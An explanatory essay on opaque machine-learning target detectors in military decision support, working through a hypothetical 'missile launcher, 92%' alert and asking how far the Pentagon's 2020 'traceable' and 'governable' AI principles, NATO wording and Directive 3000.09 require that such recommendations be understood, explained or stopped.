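# Opaque machine-learning recommendations and the Pentagon's "traceable" AI principle

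## Machine recommendations that nobody can inspect

Armed forces use decision-support systems, which are software that analyzes data and recommends a target or a course of action, for example, to a person who can accept or reject the recommendation. In February 2020 the US Defense Department, or Pentagon, adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. One requires systems to be "traceable", so that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of them, and another requires them to be "governable", so that people can disengage or deactivate them. However, many newer systems use machine learning, and even their engineers usually cannot tell from the finished model why it makes a particular recommendation.

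Suppose a program draws a box around a vehicle in an overhead image and labels it "missile launcher, 92%". An officer at a command post must then approve or reject the vehicle as a target. This example is invented, but similar detectors exist. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes one trained to find transporter erector launchers, the vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles, as part of a search for missile sites in China. The paper gives enough detail to trace how a detector produces a figure like 92%.

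### From training data to the screen

People do the first part of the work by labelling images. Cannaday and colleagues assembled 2,733 image cut-outs that contain a launcher and 2,272 that do not. Each is 64 by 64 pixels and covers a square of ground 32 metres on a side. Someone who labels such a picture has reasons that a colleague could dispute, such as the length of the chassis, the tube on its back or the prepared pad underneath. The data set records the picture and its label but not those reasons.

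The next step is to train a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A network has millions of parameters, and sometimes billions, according to Scott Sullivan in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The missile-site team started with a network already trained on a general collection of photographs. A training algorithm then repeatedly ran the labelled cut-outs through it, compared the outputs with the labels and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody supplies a definition of a launcher, so the network can come to rely on any regularity in the pixels that separates the two sets of pictures.

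Reasons that a person could check disappear during training. Before then, the officer could in principle ask the people who labelled the pictures what they saw, but afterwards the rule that sorts launchers from everything else exists only as many numbers, and no single number stands for a wheel or a tube.

The network turns a new picture's 12,288 pixel values (64 by 64, in three colors) into two numbers, one for "launcher" and one for "not a launcher". An engineer could print out every multiplication and still not understand why the picture produced those numbers. A short formula converts the two numbers into a percentage, and the officer sees a box, a label and "92%".

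Older decision-support software is easier to question. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula is fixed, so the same inputs always give the same output, and the user can check each term. A launcher detector built this way might flag any vehicle longer than twelve metres with a cylinder on top, and the officer could measure the vehicle. But such programs cope badly with situations nobody wrote a rule for, which are common on a battlefield.

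High test accuracy does not make up for the lost rule, because a detector can score well in testing for reasons that fail elsewhere. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identifies the right vehicle 99 percent of the time. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained the network on the strip of ground that remained, it still identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

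That experiment proves that the ground contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network which sees the whole picture relies on it. An earlier test that Shaya cites comes closer to proving that. Belloni and colleagues removed the background from the pictures they gave to an already trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent. On a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 97 percent in the scenes it had trained on and 23 percent in new ones. A network that saw only the vehicles scored 31 percent in the new scenes, so the background had been misleading the first network. The officer's "92%" might be based on the missile tube or on the gravel around the vehicle, and the screen would not show which.

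### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

People call a system opaque for different reasons. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), following an earlier analysis by Jenna Burrell, traces opacity to secrecy, a lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how the model computes and how people reason.

A system is opaque through secrecy when somebody knows how it works and will not tell. The launcher detector's manufacturer may keep its training images secret, and the military may classify the test results. Sullivan thinks it appropriate for targeting systems to stay classified. But giving the documentation to an officer with the right clearance completely removes this kind of opacity for that officer.

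A lack of technical training can also be fixed, though less easily. The officer may have the whole file and still be unable to read code or statistics. Documentation written for such readers helps, but a course or a specialist working nearby helps more.

The mismatch remains even when an expert has the complete file. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) describes specialists who have the source code, parameters and data sets but still find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine to form a decision. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model is opaque in practice when a competent person could work through it but there are too many connections to examine, or a retrained version replaces it before the review ends. It is opaque in principle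 when no human is in a position to understand it. They consider virtually all systems trained on large data sets opaque in both senses. The officer with a launcher on the screen cannot trace the recommendation in either case, so one definition can cover both. An opaque model is one whose path from input to output nobody can follow in terms a person can use, even with full access to its code and parameters.

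Documentation cannot fix the mismatch, because even a fully honest file would contain the same unreadable numbers, but it can describe the detector in general. An officer who read the paper by Cannaday and colleagues would learn that the launcher pictures all came from missile sites in China, which is a good reason for caution about an image from another country. The paper could not tell the officer why the detector flagged a particular image. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* points out that an explanation written before a decision can normally describe only the mechanism, because the system has not yet made the decision whose grounds it would have to give.

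Sullivan makes a similar complaint about the US-led Political Declaration on military AI of November 2023, which commits states to transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. He objects that these are parts of a model, not the model itself. Some designers try to document each recommendation. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written with the Brazilian armed forces in mind, would attach to every recommendation a justification traceable to the data sources behind it. The officer could then see which radar track and which intelligence report the system used, but might still be unable to see how a neural network weighed them.

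### What "92 percent" means

The percentage looks like the one piece of reasoning the officer does get. It is worth working through how the software produces it. Say the network's two outputs are 3.0 for "launcher" and 0.5 for "not a launcher". The usual conversion, called softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each output and takes the launcher's share of the total:

exp(3.0) / (exp(3.0) + exp(0.5)) = 20.09 / 21.73 = 0.92

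This calculation does not refer to the vehicle's features. Either a raised missile tube or a familiar-looking patch of gravel could push the first output to 3.0. An officer who cites the 92 percent to defend an approval is therefore only restating the recommendation.

The formula also does not guarantee that the detector is right 92 times in 100. Engineers call a score calibrated when it matches how often the detector is right, so that 80 percent of the pictures scored 0.8 are identified correctly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the larger networks of the time had become more accurate but also more overconfident. On a standard test with 100 categories of small pictures, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.5 percentage points for a 110-layer network and 4.9 points for an older five-layer design.

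They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a single number. Engineers choose that number by checking the scores against pictures they kept out of training. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the gap to 1.3 points. Dividing by 2 would change the launcher's outputs to 1.5 and 0.25, and the screen would show 78 percent instead of 92 for the same picture, with the same label and network parameters.

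Guo and colleagues assume that the pictures used for the adjustment come from the same distribution as those the network will process later. In war, an enemy will try to break that assumption with camouflage and decoys. Even a calibrated score is only an average, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) stresses that it can be far from the true probability for a particular case. Suppose half of the vehicles scoring 0.92 stand in open desert, where the detector is right 99 percent of the time, and half stand under trees, where it is right 85 percent of the time. The average is exactly 92 percent, so the score is perfectly calibrated, but it is too low for every vehicle in the desert and too high for every vehicle under trees.

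A larger share of a detector's alarms are false when its targets are rare. The detector that Cannaday and colleagues built for whole missile sites, a separate model from the launcher detector, reached about 99 percent accuracy in testing, where one picture in five showed a real site. They then ran it over some 90,000 square kilometres of southeast China, cut into 19.7 million overlapping pieces, and kept only detections that scored at least 0.9. After they merged neighboring detections, 354 candidate sites remained. Sixteen, or 4.5 percent, were real, and the other 338 were high-confidence false alarms. The detector missed none of the known sites. Adding separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launchers cut the list to 55 candidates, including all sixteen real sites.

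### Explanations and reliance

There are broadly two ways to give the officer more than a score. One is to replace the opaque model with an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. For example, a short decision tree could check whether the vehicle is longer than twelve metres and whether it carries a cylinder. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* reported in 2018 that such models generally performed worse than deep networks, sometimes too badly to be useful. Sullivan more cautiously describes this trade-off between interpretability and performance as a belief among researchers.

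The alternative is to keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which the model itself or a separate method produces after the output. On the officer's screen, this might be a patch of color over the rear of the vehicle or the sentence "raised tube visible". Such an explanation can be convincing but false. It is faithful only if it shows what determined the output. If the detector reacted to the launch pad, color over the tube would be unfaithful, however sensible it looked. A faithful explanation would color the pad instead, which would give the officer a reason to look again.

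The officer can trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong recommendation when the person could have discovered the error. For example, the officer accepts the software's identification of a fuel truck as a launcher, although a second photograph on the desk shows the hoses. Matthias Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, also counts omissions, as when the officer overlooks a real launcher because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right, or trusting it less than an equally good human source. For example, the officer dismisses a correct launcher alert but would have believed an analyst with the same track record.

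Appropriate reliance means accepting a machine's recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, such as approving a real launcher but rejecting a fuel truck mistaken for one. No general attitude toward machines will produce appropriate reliance. Someone who rejected all 354 candidates in the Chinese search would have been right 338 times but would have missed every missile site.

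### The officer's position

Armed forces use decision-support systems for more than target recognition. Klaus describes systems that combine reports from drones and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield, draft courses of action and help staff carry out orders. Decision-support systems also estimate the effects of weapons and the likely harm to civilians, and some, like Israel's Habsora, generate targets. Holland Michel finds uses on every timescale, from strikes that staffs plan over weeks to air defense, where people have seconds to act. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) attributes commanders' interest to the amount of information they must integrate quickly. It warns that these systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

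Speed comes partly from merging steps. In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC imagines a system that identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank with 85 percent confidence, judges it a threat and proposes long-range artillery, all in one output. When different people handled identification, threat assessment and choice of weapon, each could object. With such a system, one person approves or refuses the whole recommendation, and the ICRC fears that this person will approve it without scrutiny.

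That person can sometimes judge a recommendation without understanding the system that made it. Wood and Rebera describe a security service whose software flags an unarmed individual as a threat. A human reviews the video, sees no weapon and rejects the alert without knowing how the network works. The reviewer could do this because he or she had an independent view of the scene, time to look and the authority to refuse. The officer with the launcher may have only a minute to decide and the image that the detector has already processed, which shows a vehicle half hidden under netting. What would that officer need to judge the recommendation and not merely pass it on?

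## What the words "traceable" and "governable" require

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, recommended five principles for AI. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted an edited version in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, and the Pentagon announced it three days later. For the officer with a launcher on the screen, the edits changed who must understand the detector and how it must stop.

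The first principle in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, "responsible", requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The "traceable" and "governable" principles do not mention judgment, but an officer can hardly exercise it without some understanding of the system and some power to stop it. The Defense Innovation Board drew a similar connection in the long version of its *AI Principles*, comparing a commander's responsibility to informed consent and arguing that commanders and operators need appropriate information about how a system behaves.

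The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on its study, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. However, it could only advise on what the Pentagon should do, and the short version of its *AI Principles* leaves that decision to the Pentagon alone.

### From recommendation to policy

The main differences between the two versions come down to a few words:

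| | Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of both principles | "should" | "will" |
| What "traceable" applies to | the "AI engineering discipline" | "AI capabilities" |
| Who must understand | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| What a "governable" system must avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How it stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
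| When it stops | after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | after "unintended behavior" |

The Board's version of "traceable" required the Pentagon's AI engineering profession as a whole to be advanced enough for technical experts to understand the department's systems. A department with excellent engineers could arguably meet that standard and still field a detector that nobody had studied closely. The 2020 text applies the requirement to the AI capabilities themselves, so the officer can ask whether this particular detector complies.

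Changing "should" to "will" turned a goal into a commitment. At the announcement, officials told reporters that they would not field systems that failed the principles, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). But the commitment did not yet bind suppliers. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, proposed "non-obligatory language" in contracts asking companies how they planned to follow the principles, with no enforcement at first.

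Shanahan presented "relevant personnel" as an improvement on the Board's wording, telling reporters that it was broader than "technical experts" (Air Force Times, *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*). It is broader, since it can cover the officer at the command post, the commander and the military lawyer as well as the engineer. But it does not name any of them, so the Pentagon could decide that only engineers and testers are relevant to the launcher detector. The Defense Innovation Board would probably have included the officer, because it wrote elsewhere in its long version that commanders, operators and legal advisers all need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority.

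A less noticeable edit loosened the requirement. The Board wanted experts to understand the methods "of its AI systems", meaning the Pentagon's own. The final text refers to methods "applicable to AI capabilities", which a general course on neural networks might satisfy without covering the launcher detector. There is no sign that anyone intended this. Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers adapting the language to the department, and said they had kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations.

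"Governable" caused more argument. Board members rewrote it at the public meeting where they voted. Their draft required systems to be able to "disengage or deactivate" anything that showed unintended behavior, without specifying who or what would do so. Breaking Defense reported in October 2019 that board member Danny Hillis felt strongly that the text should include the word "human", while Milo Medin thought the draft already allowed for a human. They settled on "human or automated". The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list seven members who debated the "off switch question" before everyone voted in favor.

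Four months later the Pentagon removed "human or automated", which brought the text almost back to the draft. Grammatically, the final text gives the ability to disengage or deactivate to the AI capabilities and does not mention a person. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) summarizes the principle as requiring that human operators have this ability. That is a natural reading, but an automatic cut-out would satisfy the wording even if the officer had no off switch.

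The Defense Innovation Board had a reason for not demanding a complete off switch. In a note to the long version of its report, it observed that the Pentagon might already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. A missile in flight is an obvious example, and a recommendation that someone has already acted on is similar.

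### What a complete file would tell the officer

Each phrase in the "traceable" principle could refer either to how people built a system or to why the system produced a particular output. The officer needs to know the second to judge the box on the screen. Would a complete and honest file on the launcher detector, with nothing classified, satisfy the principle, and would it explain the box?

The principle requires "an appropriate understanding", and the Pentagon deliberately left vague how much people must know. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, objected in a PBS report that the word "appropriate" is "open to a lot of interpretations". Shanahan answered such worries by arguing that specific restrictions could become outdated as technology changes. US diplomats had defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons on similar grounds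 in 2016. They argued that no single standard fits every weapon, because the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's task and how close civilians are.

An officer who approves strikes needs to know more about the software involved than a clerk whose software forecasts demand for spare parts, which is a reasonable argument for flexibility. But neither the officer nor an inspector can tell from the word "appropriate" how much knowledge is enough.

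The rest of the principle lists what people must understand. For the launcher detector, "the technology" is the neural network, and "development processes" are the labelling, training and testing. Both phrases concern how people built the detector, and the file covers them.

The meaning of "operational methods" is less clear. It can mean how the armed forces use the system, such as which images they feed into it and who approves its alerts, which a manual covers. It can also mean how the system works while it is running, which is closer to what the officer wants to know. Even then, the file could describe only the arithmetic that the system applies to every picture. That description would not explain why one of them scored 92 percent.

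"Transparent and auditable methodologies" let somebody check the work afterwards. An auditor could run the stored image through the same version of the network and get 92 percent again. That would confirm the record of what the officer saw, but the auditor still would not know whether the missile tube or the gravel produced the score.

"Data sources" can mean the data behind a single recommendation as well as the data used in training. The file might show which satellite took the picture and when, and the officer could then reject an alert that came from a week-old image. This helps the officer judge the alert, but it identifies only what went into the network. The last phrase, "design procedure and documentation", again concerns how the system is built.

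Full documentation of an opaque model can therefore satisfy every phrase of the principle. Suppose engineers train two detectors on the same cut-outs with the same procedure, and by chance one learns to rely on the missile tube and the other on the prepared ground beneath the vehicle. If both score equally well in ordinary tests, their files could be the same apart from the parameters, which nobody can read. Both detectors would be traceable, but the officer could not tell whether the one that drew the box relied on the tube or the ground.

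The Defense Innovation Board's commentary on its own wording supports this reading. To make a system traceable during development, the Board recommended giving design documents and data sources to the people in the department who need them. It pointed to "datasheets", which record why and how a data set was collected, and "model cards", which are similar documents for models. For systems already in use, it recommended reviews after a deployment and logs of who used the system and for what purpose. The Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the United States had approved in May 2019.

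Beyond documentation, the Board suggested automatically probing systems that keep learning after they enter service, using hypothetical cases to check for bias and brittleness. An engineer could use such probing to tell the two launcher detectors apart. The engineer could erase the vehicle from a picture, leave the ground and see whether the score fell, much as researchers did with the radar images of military vehicles. This would reveal something about what drives the score without requiring the engineer to interpret the network's internal workings. But the Board offered probing as one possible approach, and the principle does not require it.

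The Board also discussed explanations of individual recommendations, but under another principle, "reliable", which concerns testing. It wrote that there may be a need for explainable AI, meaning AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation or action. It called the ability to understand that logic critical to trust, at least in the near term, and thought systems should meet a higher standard when lives are at stake. None of this entered the wording of the five principles. The Board also knew about the problem of opaque models, which it called the "black box" problem, and hoped research on making AI results reproducible would help.

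Some readers nevertheless took the principles to rule out opaque models. Breaking Defense summarized the Board's recommendations as meaning that AI cannot be a "black box" and must make decisions in a way humans can understand. The word "appropriate" gives this reading some support, because an officer deciding whether to destroy a vehicle arguably lacks an appropriate understanding of the detector until someone can explain why it flagged that vehicle.

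However, officials had also promised not to field systems that failed the principles, so under the strict reading the Pentagon would have given up opaque target detectors in February 2020. But according to Klare, the budget request it presented that month included $800 million for Shanahan's center and for Project Maven, a program that uses algorithms to find possible targets in video footage. Since the Pentagon was expanding such work, it probably meant that documentation, testing and training would be enough to satisfy the principles.

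### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO's wording comes closer to addressing the officer's problem. The "Explainability and Traceability" principle in its first AI strategy required military AI systems to "be appropriately understandable and transparent", as Scott Sullivan reports in his Lieber Institute essay. Under this wording, people must be able to understand the system itself, not only the methods and documents behind it. Complete documentation would not make the launcher detector understandable in that sense. But "appropriately" gives NATO members the same discretion that "appropriate" gives the Pentagon, and the quoted words do not specify whether anyone must be able to understand each output.

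The Political Declaration of November 2023 is narrower. The file on the launcher detector could fully meet the Declaration's "transparent and auditable" standard. Sullivan found no reference to explainability or interpretability in the Declaration. He also found that NATO's revised AI strategy reaffirmed the original principles and acknowledged more complex models but set no goals for explaining them.

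Sullivan concludes that most recent efforts have moved away from explainable AI. He suggests that ChatGPT and similar systems probably encouraged developers to build first and deal with explanations later, and that the supposed trade-off between interpretability and performance may have reinforced that habit.

His account fits NATO better than it fits the Pentagon. The Declaration's list of methodologies, data sources, procedures and documentation repeats the end of the Pentagon's 2020 principle almost word for word, and that principle did not mention explainability either. The United States therefore had no stronger commitment to explainability to abandon when it offered other states wording that its own defense department had used for more than three years. The Pentagon had even added the word "explainable" to its directive on autonomous weapons ten months before the Declaration, although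 in a limited sense.

### Stopping a system that only gives advice

"Governable" suits machines that act on their own. If a drone flies toward the wrong target, an operator who can switch it off may prevent the damage. The launcher detector only draws boxes, and the officer can already reject any of them. Being able to switch it off also lets the officer stop it from drawing more.

People can shut a system down for "unintended behavior" only if they notice it, and a box marking a false alarm looks the same as a box marking a real site. Most of the candidate sites in the search of southeast China were false alarms, though the detector was working as designed. Nobody would shut the system down over one false alarm, because some errors are expected. A long series of them would be a good reason to, but the staff would first have to discover that the alarms were false. The Defense Innovation Board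 acknowledged that users of predictive decision aids may have no "ground truth", or known correct answer, to compare an output with.

The other half of the principle, which requires an ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", could help sooner. The Board wanted AI systems to detect when they had left their intended domain and then either request guidance from a human operator or halt. A launcher detector built this way might give no score to a picture of terrain unlike anything in its training images. Medin told reporters that conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor a less predictable AI. Breaking Defense compared this to the mechanical gear that kept old fighter planes from shooting their own propellers.

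A rule of this kind might block every alert from a cloudy image or an unfamiliar region. People could write the rule without understanding the network, and the officer would see fewer bad recommendations. But fixed rules catch only the problems somebody has anticipated. This one would let through a box the detector drew because of gravel, if the image was clear and the region familiar.

Staff may also switch a system off too late. Suppose the detector flags a vehicle at 10:00, the officer approves it at 10:01 and an artillery battery fires at 10:04. At 10:30 a drone sends back pictures of a burned fuel truck, and the staff switch the detector off. They have done what the principle requires, but the truck has already been destroyed, and the detector's other alerts from that morning are still on target lists.

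*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which one recommendation leads to the next. Software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the software produces another plan that uses only the forces already nearby, including a munition with a larger blast radius. If the staff then switched off the part that ranks targets, the chosen target, the plan and the estimate of civilian harm would remain in use until somebody withdrew them.

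To withdraw earlier recommendations, the staff must know where each one went. The Defense Innovation Board warned about "undeclared consumers", a software engineers' term for a problem in which other systems use a program's output. The Board's advice on logs, which it gave under "traceable", would help because a good log would let the staff recall and recheck every alert from the morning. Even records that cannot explain a recommendation can help people undo it. However, neither principle requires anyone to recall earlier recommendations after a shutdown.

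The staff must also be able to work without the system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments on their own. Officers who had lost that ability might hesitate to switch off a detector they suspected was wrong.

The Pentagon's wording could cover this problem. A loss of skill is an "unintended consequence", and so is a habit of approving boxes without looking. The Board's narrower phrase, "harm or disruption", would have covered them less clearly. On this broad reading, the Pentagon would have to monitor how people use a decision-support system as well as how the software behaves. But the only remedy the principle names is to disengage or deactivate the system, which is a crude remedy when the problem is that an officer has stopped checking.

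### What the weapons directive adds

The Pentagon has more detailed rules for weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on January 25, 2023 and replaced a 2012 directive. It repeats the five principles almost word for word, so the May 2021 memorandum on implementing them (Department of Defense, 2021) had left their wording almost unchanged. An order to revise the directive came later, but the 2023 text shows how much the Pentagon was then willing to require for weapons.

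The directive does use the word "explainable". Designers must choose technology and data that are "explainable by relevant personnel", and those personnel must also be able to inspect and audit both. An engineer who could describe how the launcher detector's network learned and where its pictures came from would seem to meet this requirement, since it is the technology and the data that people must be able to explain. A stricter reader could reply that a technology is not explainable if nobody can account for its outputs. The directive's glossary doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it defines "failure" and "operating state" but not "explainable". Even on the lenient reading, the directive requires slightly more than the 2020 principle, because somebody must be able to explain the technology as well as understand it.

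The directive also sets rules for the screens and controls that operators use, with the stated purpose of letting them make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A screen could meet all of these requirements by showing that the detector is running, that one camera has failed and that the next step needs the officer's approval, without showing why the system flagged the vehicle.

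The rules on training probably help the officer's judgment more. The armed services must certify that operators have trained in a system's capabilities and in the tactics and procedures for using it. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and where it fails in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to defeat it. An officer trained this way might know that the detector often mistakes fuel trucks under netting for launchers. That would not explain this box, but it would be a good reason to ask for a second photograph.

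The directive is also more exact about when operators must be able to stop a system. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". The "governable" principle sets no such deadline, even though switching a system off is useful only if there is still time to prevent the harm.

### The same detector outside a weapon

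These requirements do not apply to most software that only advises, because the Department of Defense's 2023 directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The 2012 version had a similar limit. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board pointed out that it addressed neither AI as such nor AI capabilities unrelated to weapons. The 2023 version added rules on AI, but only for weapon systems.

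The directive can apply to one copy of a program and not to another, even if the picture and the "92%" are the same in both cases. Suppose the army builds the launcher detector into the controls of a missile battery. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that cue potential targets to operators or prioritize selected ones, as long as an operator decides what to engage. The battery would therefore fall under the directive, and its crew would have to receive certified training. Suppose instead that an intelligence staff runs the detector on an ordinary computer and sends its list of vehicles to the battery. The computer is probably not a weapon system, so the directive would not apply to it.

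Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this omission is a serious gap. They write that the directive does not cover systems that analyze intelligence, generate target recommendations or give commanders ranked courses of action. They think these systems have received little scrutiny because policymakers assume human judgment is safe as long as software only shapes the use of force and does not carry it out. In their view, the software has already narrowed the choices before the person begins to decide. For example, an officer who receives a list of ten vehicles never considers the ones the software left out.

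Their description of the gap needs two qualifications. The directive covers target recommendations made within a weapon system, as the battery example shows. The five principles also apply to all of the Pentagon's AI, in combat and non-combat functions, so they cover decision-support systems. But the principles are far less specific than the directive. They do not require anyone to certify that the officer who reads the intelligence staff's list has trained on the detector, or to design the screen to show whether the detector is working properly.

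Extending the directive to decision-support systems would fix that, but it would not give the officer a reason for any particular recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore propose additions to the directive. They want a named individual to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting process. The Pentagon would also have to conduct a legal review of decision-support systems as a means or method of warfare.

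Their most relevant proposal concerns "chain-of-thought" traces, the text in which some language models work through a problem before they answer. They would require the Pentagon to keep these traces in readable form so that people can explain and audit a system's outputs. Separately, they suggest the Pentagon could limit its purchases to systems whose traces are faithful and whose suppliers have declared the systems' limits in interpretability. Unlike a file about training data, a trace concerns a single recommendation, so if the trace were faithful, an officer could dispute the reasoning in it.

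The launcher detector produces no such text, so there is no written reasoning to keep. Its supplier could still make the declaration, but would then have to tell the Pentagon before the sale that nobody could explain to the officer why the detector flagged a particular vehicle.

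## Arguments over whether judgment needs inspection

The case against approving opaque recommendations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge a recommendation, a person must weigh the reasons for it.
2. An opaque model gives that person no reasons to weigh.
3. Therefore a person who approves an opaque model's recommendation has not judged it.

If this is right, the officer who approves the box on the screen has not met the Pentagon's requirement to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the officer cannot get reasons elsewhere, and a second photograph might provide some.

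An argument can also work for a commander's decision to use a detector but fail for an officer's decision about a single vehicle. Before the officer sees any box, the commander has decided to use the detector over a particular region, with particular images and a minimum score. That decision depends on how often the detector is right under those conditions. The officer has to decide whether this vehicle is a launcher.

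### Sullivan's legal argument

In his Lieber Institute essay, Scott Sullivan makes a legal case against opaque models. He points out that explanations matter throughout the law. Police officers must state their grounds for an arrest, for example, and judges write opinions to justify their rulings. In war, the legality of an attack often depends on whether the attacker's explanation is true. Sullivan tests opaque models against the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

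Distinction requires combatants to use reasonable judgment to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan sees the most promise for AI here, because software that finds patterns in large datasets may be more accurate than people. But some cases depend on what a person is doing, as when a civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in the fighting. Under a US handbook on naval law, combatants must then make an "honest determination" from the relevant facts available. Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly do so without knowing the basis for the software's output.

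Proportionality requires a commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of the attack. Software may estimate the harm well, but the advantage changes with the course of the war, and Sullivan cites Germany's position that nobody can calculate it in the abstract. If an opaque model weighs the two, the commander cannot tell how it traded one against the other. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns that protection for civilians may decline as armed forces replace the qualitative judgments the law requires with probabilistic outputs.

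The rules on precautions require commanders to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Sullivan thinks it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.

Sullivan's argument is hardest to answer on proportionality, since no test can score a system on how well it weighs civilian lives against a missile launcher. But the argument applies only to software that does this weighing, and the launcher detector doesn't. The officer can count the houses near the vehicle and consider what destroying a launcher would achieve that day without knowing why the detector drew its box. Sullivan's argument is weaker on precautions, because the officer has to verify the target, not the software's reasoning. A drone picture of fuel hoses would expose the error whatever the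 network had relied on. But if the officer has only the detector's output, Sullivan is right that there is little to verify the target with.

A commander might also argue that the law leaves room to rely on a well-tested detector. According to *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, targeting decisions must meet the relatively subjective standard of a "reasonable commander", which gives people in the field considerable discretion. But that discretion covers the commander's own assessment, so it does not help a commander who never made one. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the Israeli military's reported use of these systems since October 2023 and warn that they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

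Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, apply the same rules to weapons and find no ban on opaque AI as such. The law requires foresight, because an attacker must compare the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause with the advantage "anticipated". It does not penalize a reasonable mistake made in good faith. They conclude that using a fully opaque system could still be unlawful, because nobody could foresee its behavior well enough.

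Yet they do not ask commanders to inspect algorithms in the field, where nobody has the time or, usually, the training. A commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation". On this view, opacity causes legal trouble mainly in the decision to use a system, whereas Sullivan's argument applies to each attack. Both can be right, because choosing a suitable detector satisfies only part of the law, and someone must still take feasible steps to verify each target.

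### Do people know their own reasons?

Defenders of opaque models often reply that people cannot give the true reasons for their decisions either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics hold software to a standard that no person meets. They quote a researcher who says that human lenders are more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one, a reason the lenders would be unlikely to write down. People explain their decisions in a few sentences about their beliefs and aims, not by describing what happened in their brains, and Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of explanation from software. Bonezzi (2022) reports three experiments suggesting that people do demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms.

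In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an Army reserve lawyer, applies this reply to war. Kovite describes an experiment in which people memorized pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to think of Tide when the experimenter asked them to name a laundry detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box or having a mother who used Tide, and never mentioned the word pairs. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly switched the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. They noticed the switch only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

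Soldiers can be just as unaware of what drives their decisions. In 2011, US troops in Afghanistan who had been attacked every day for a week mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men building a fighting position, and thought at least one was armed. Their commander authorized an air attack. Kovite suspects that the recent attacks and the troops' nerves shaped what they saw.

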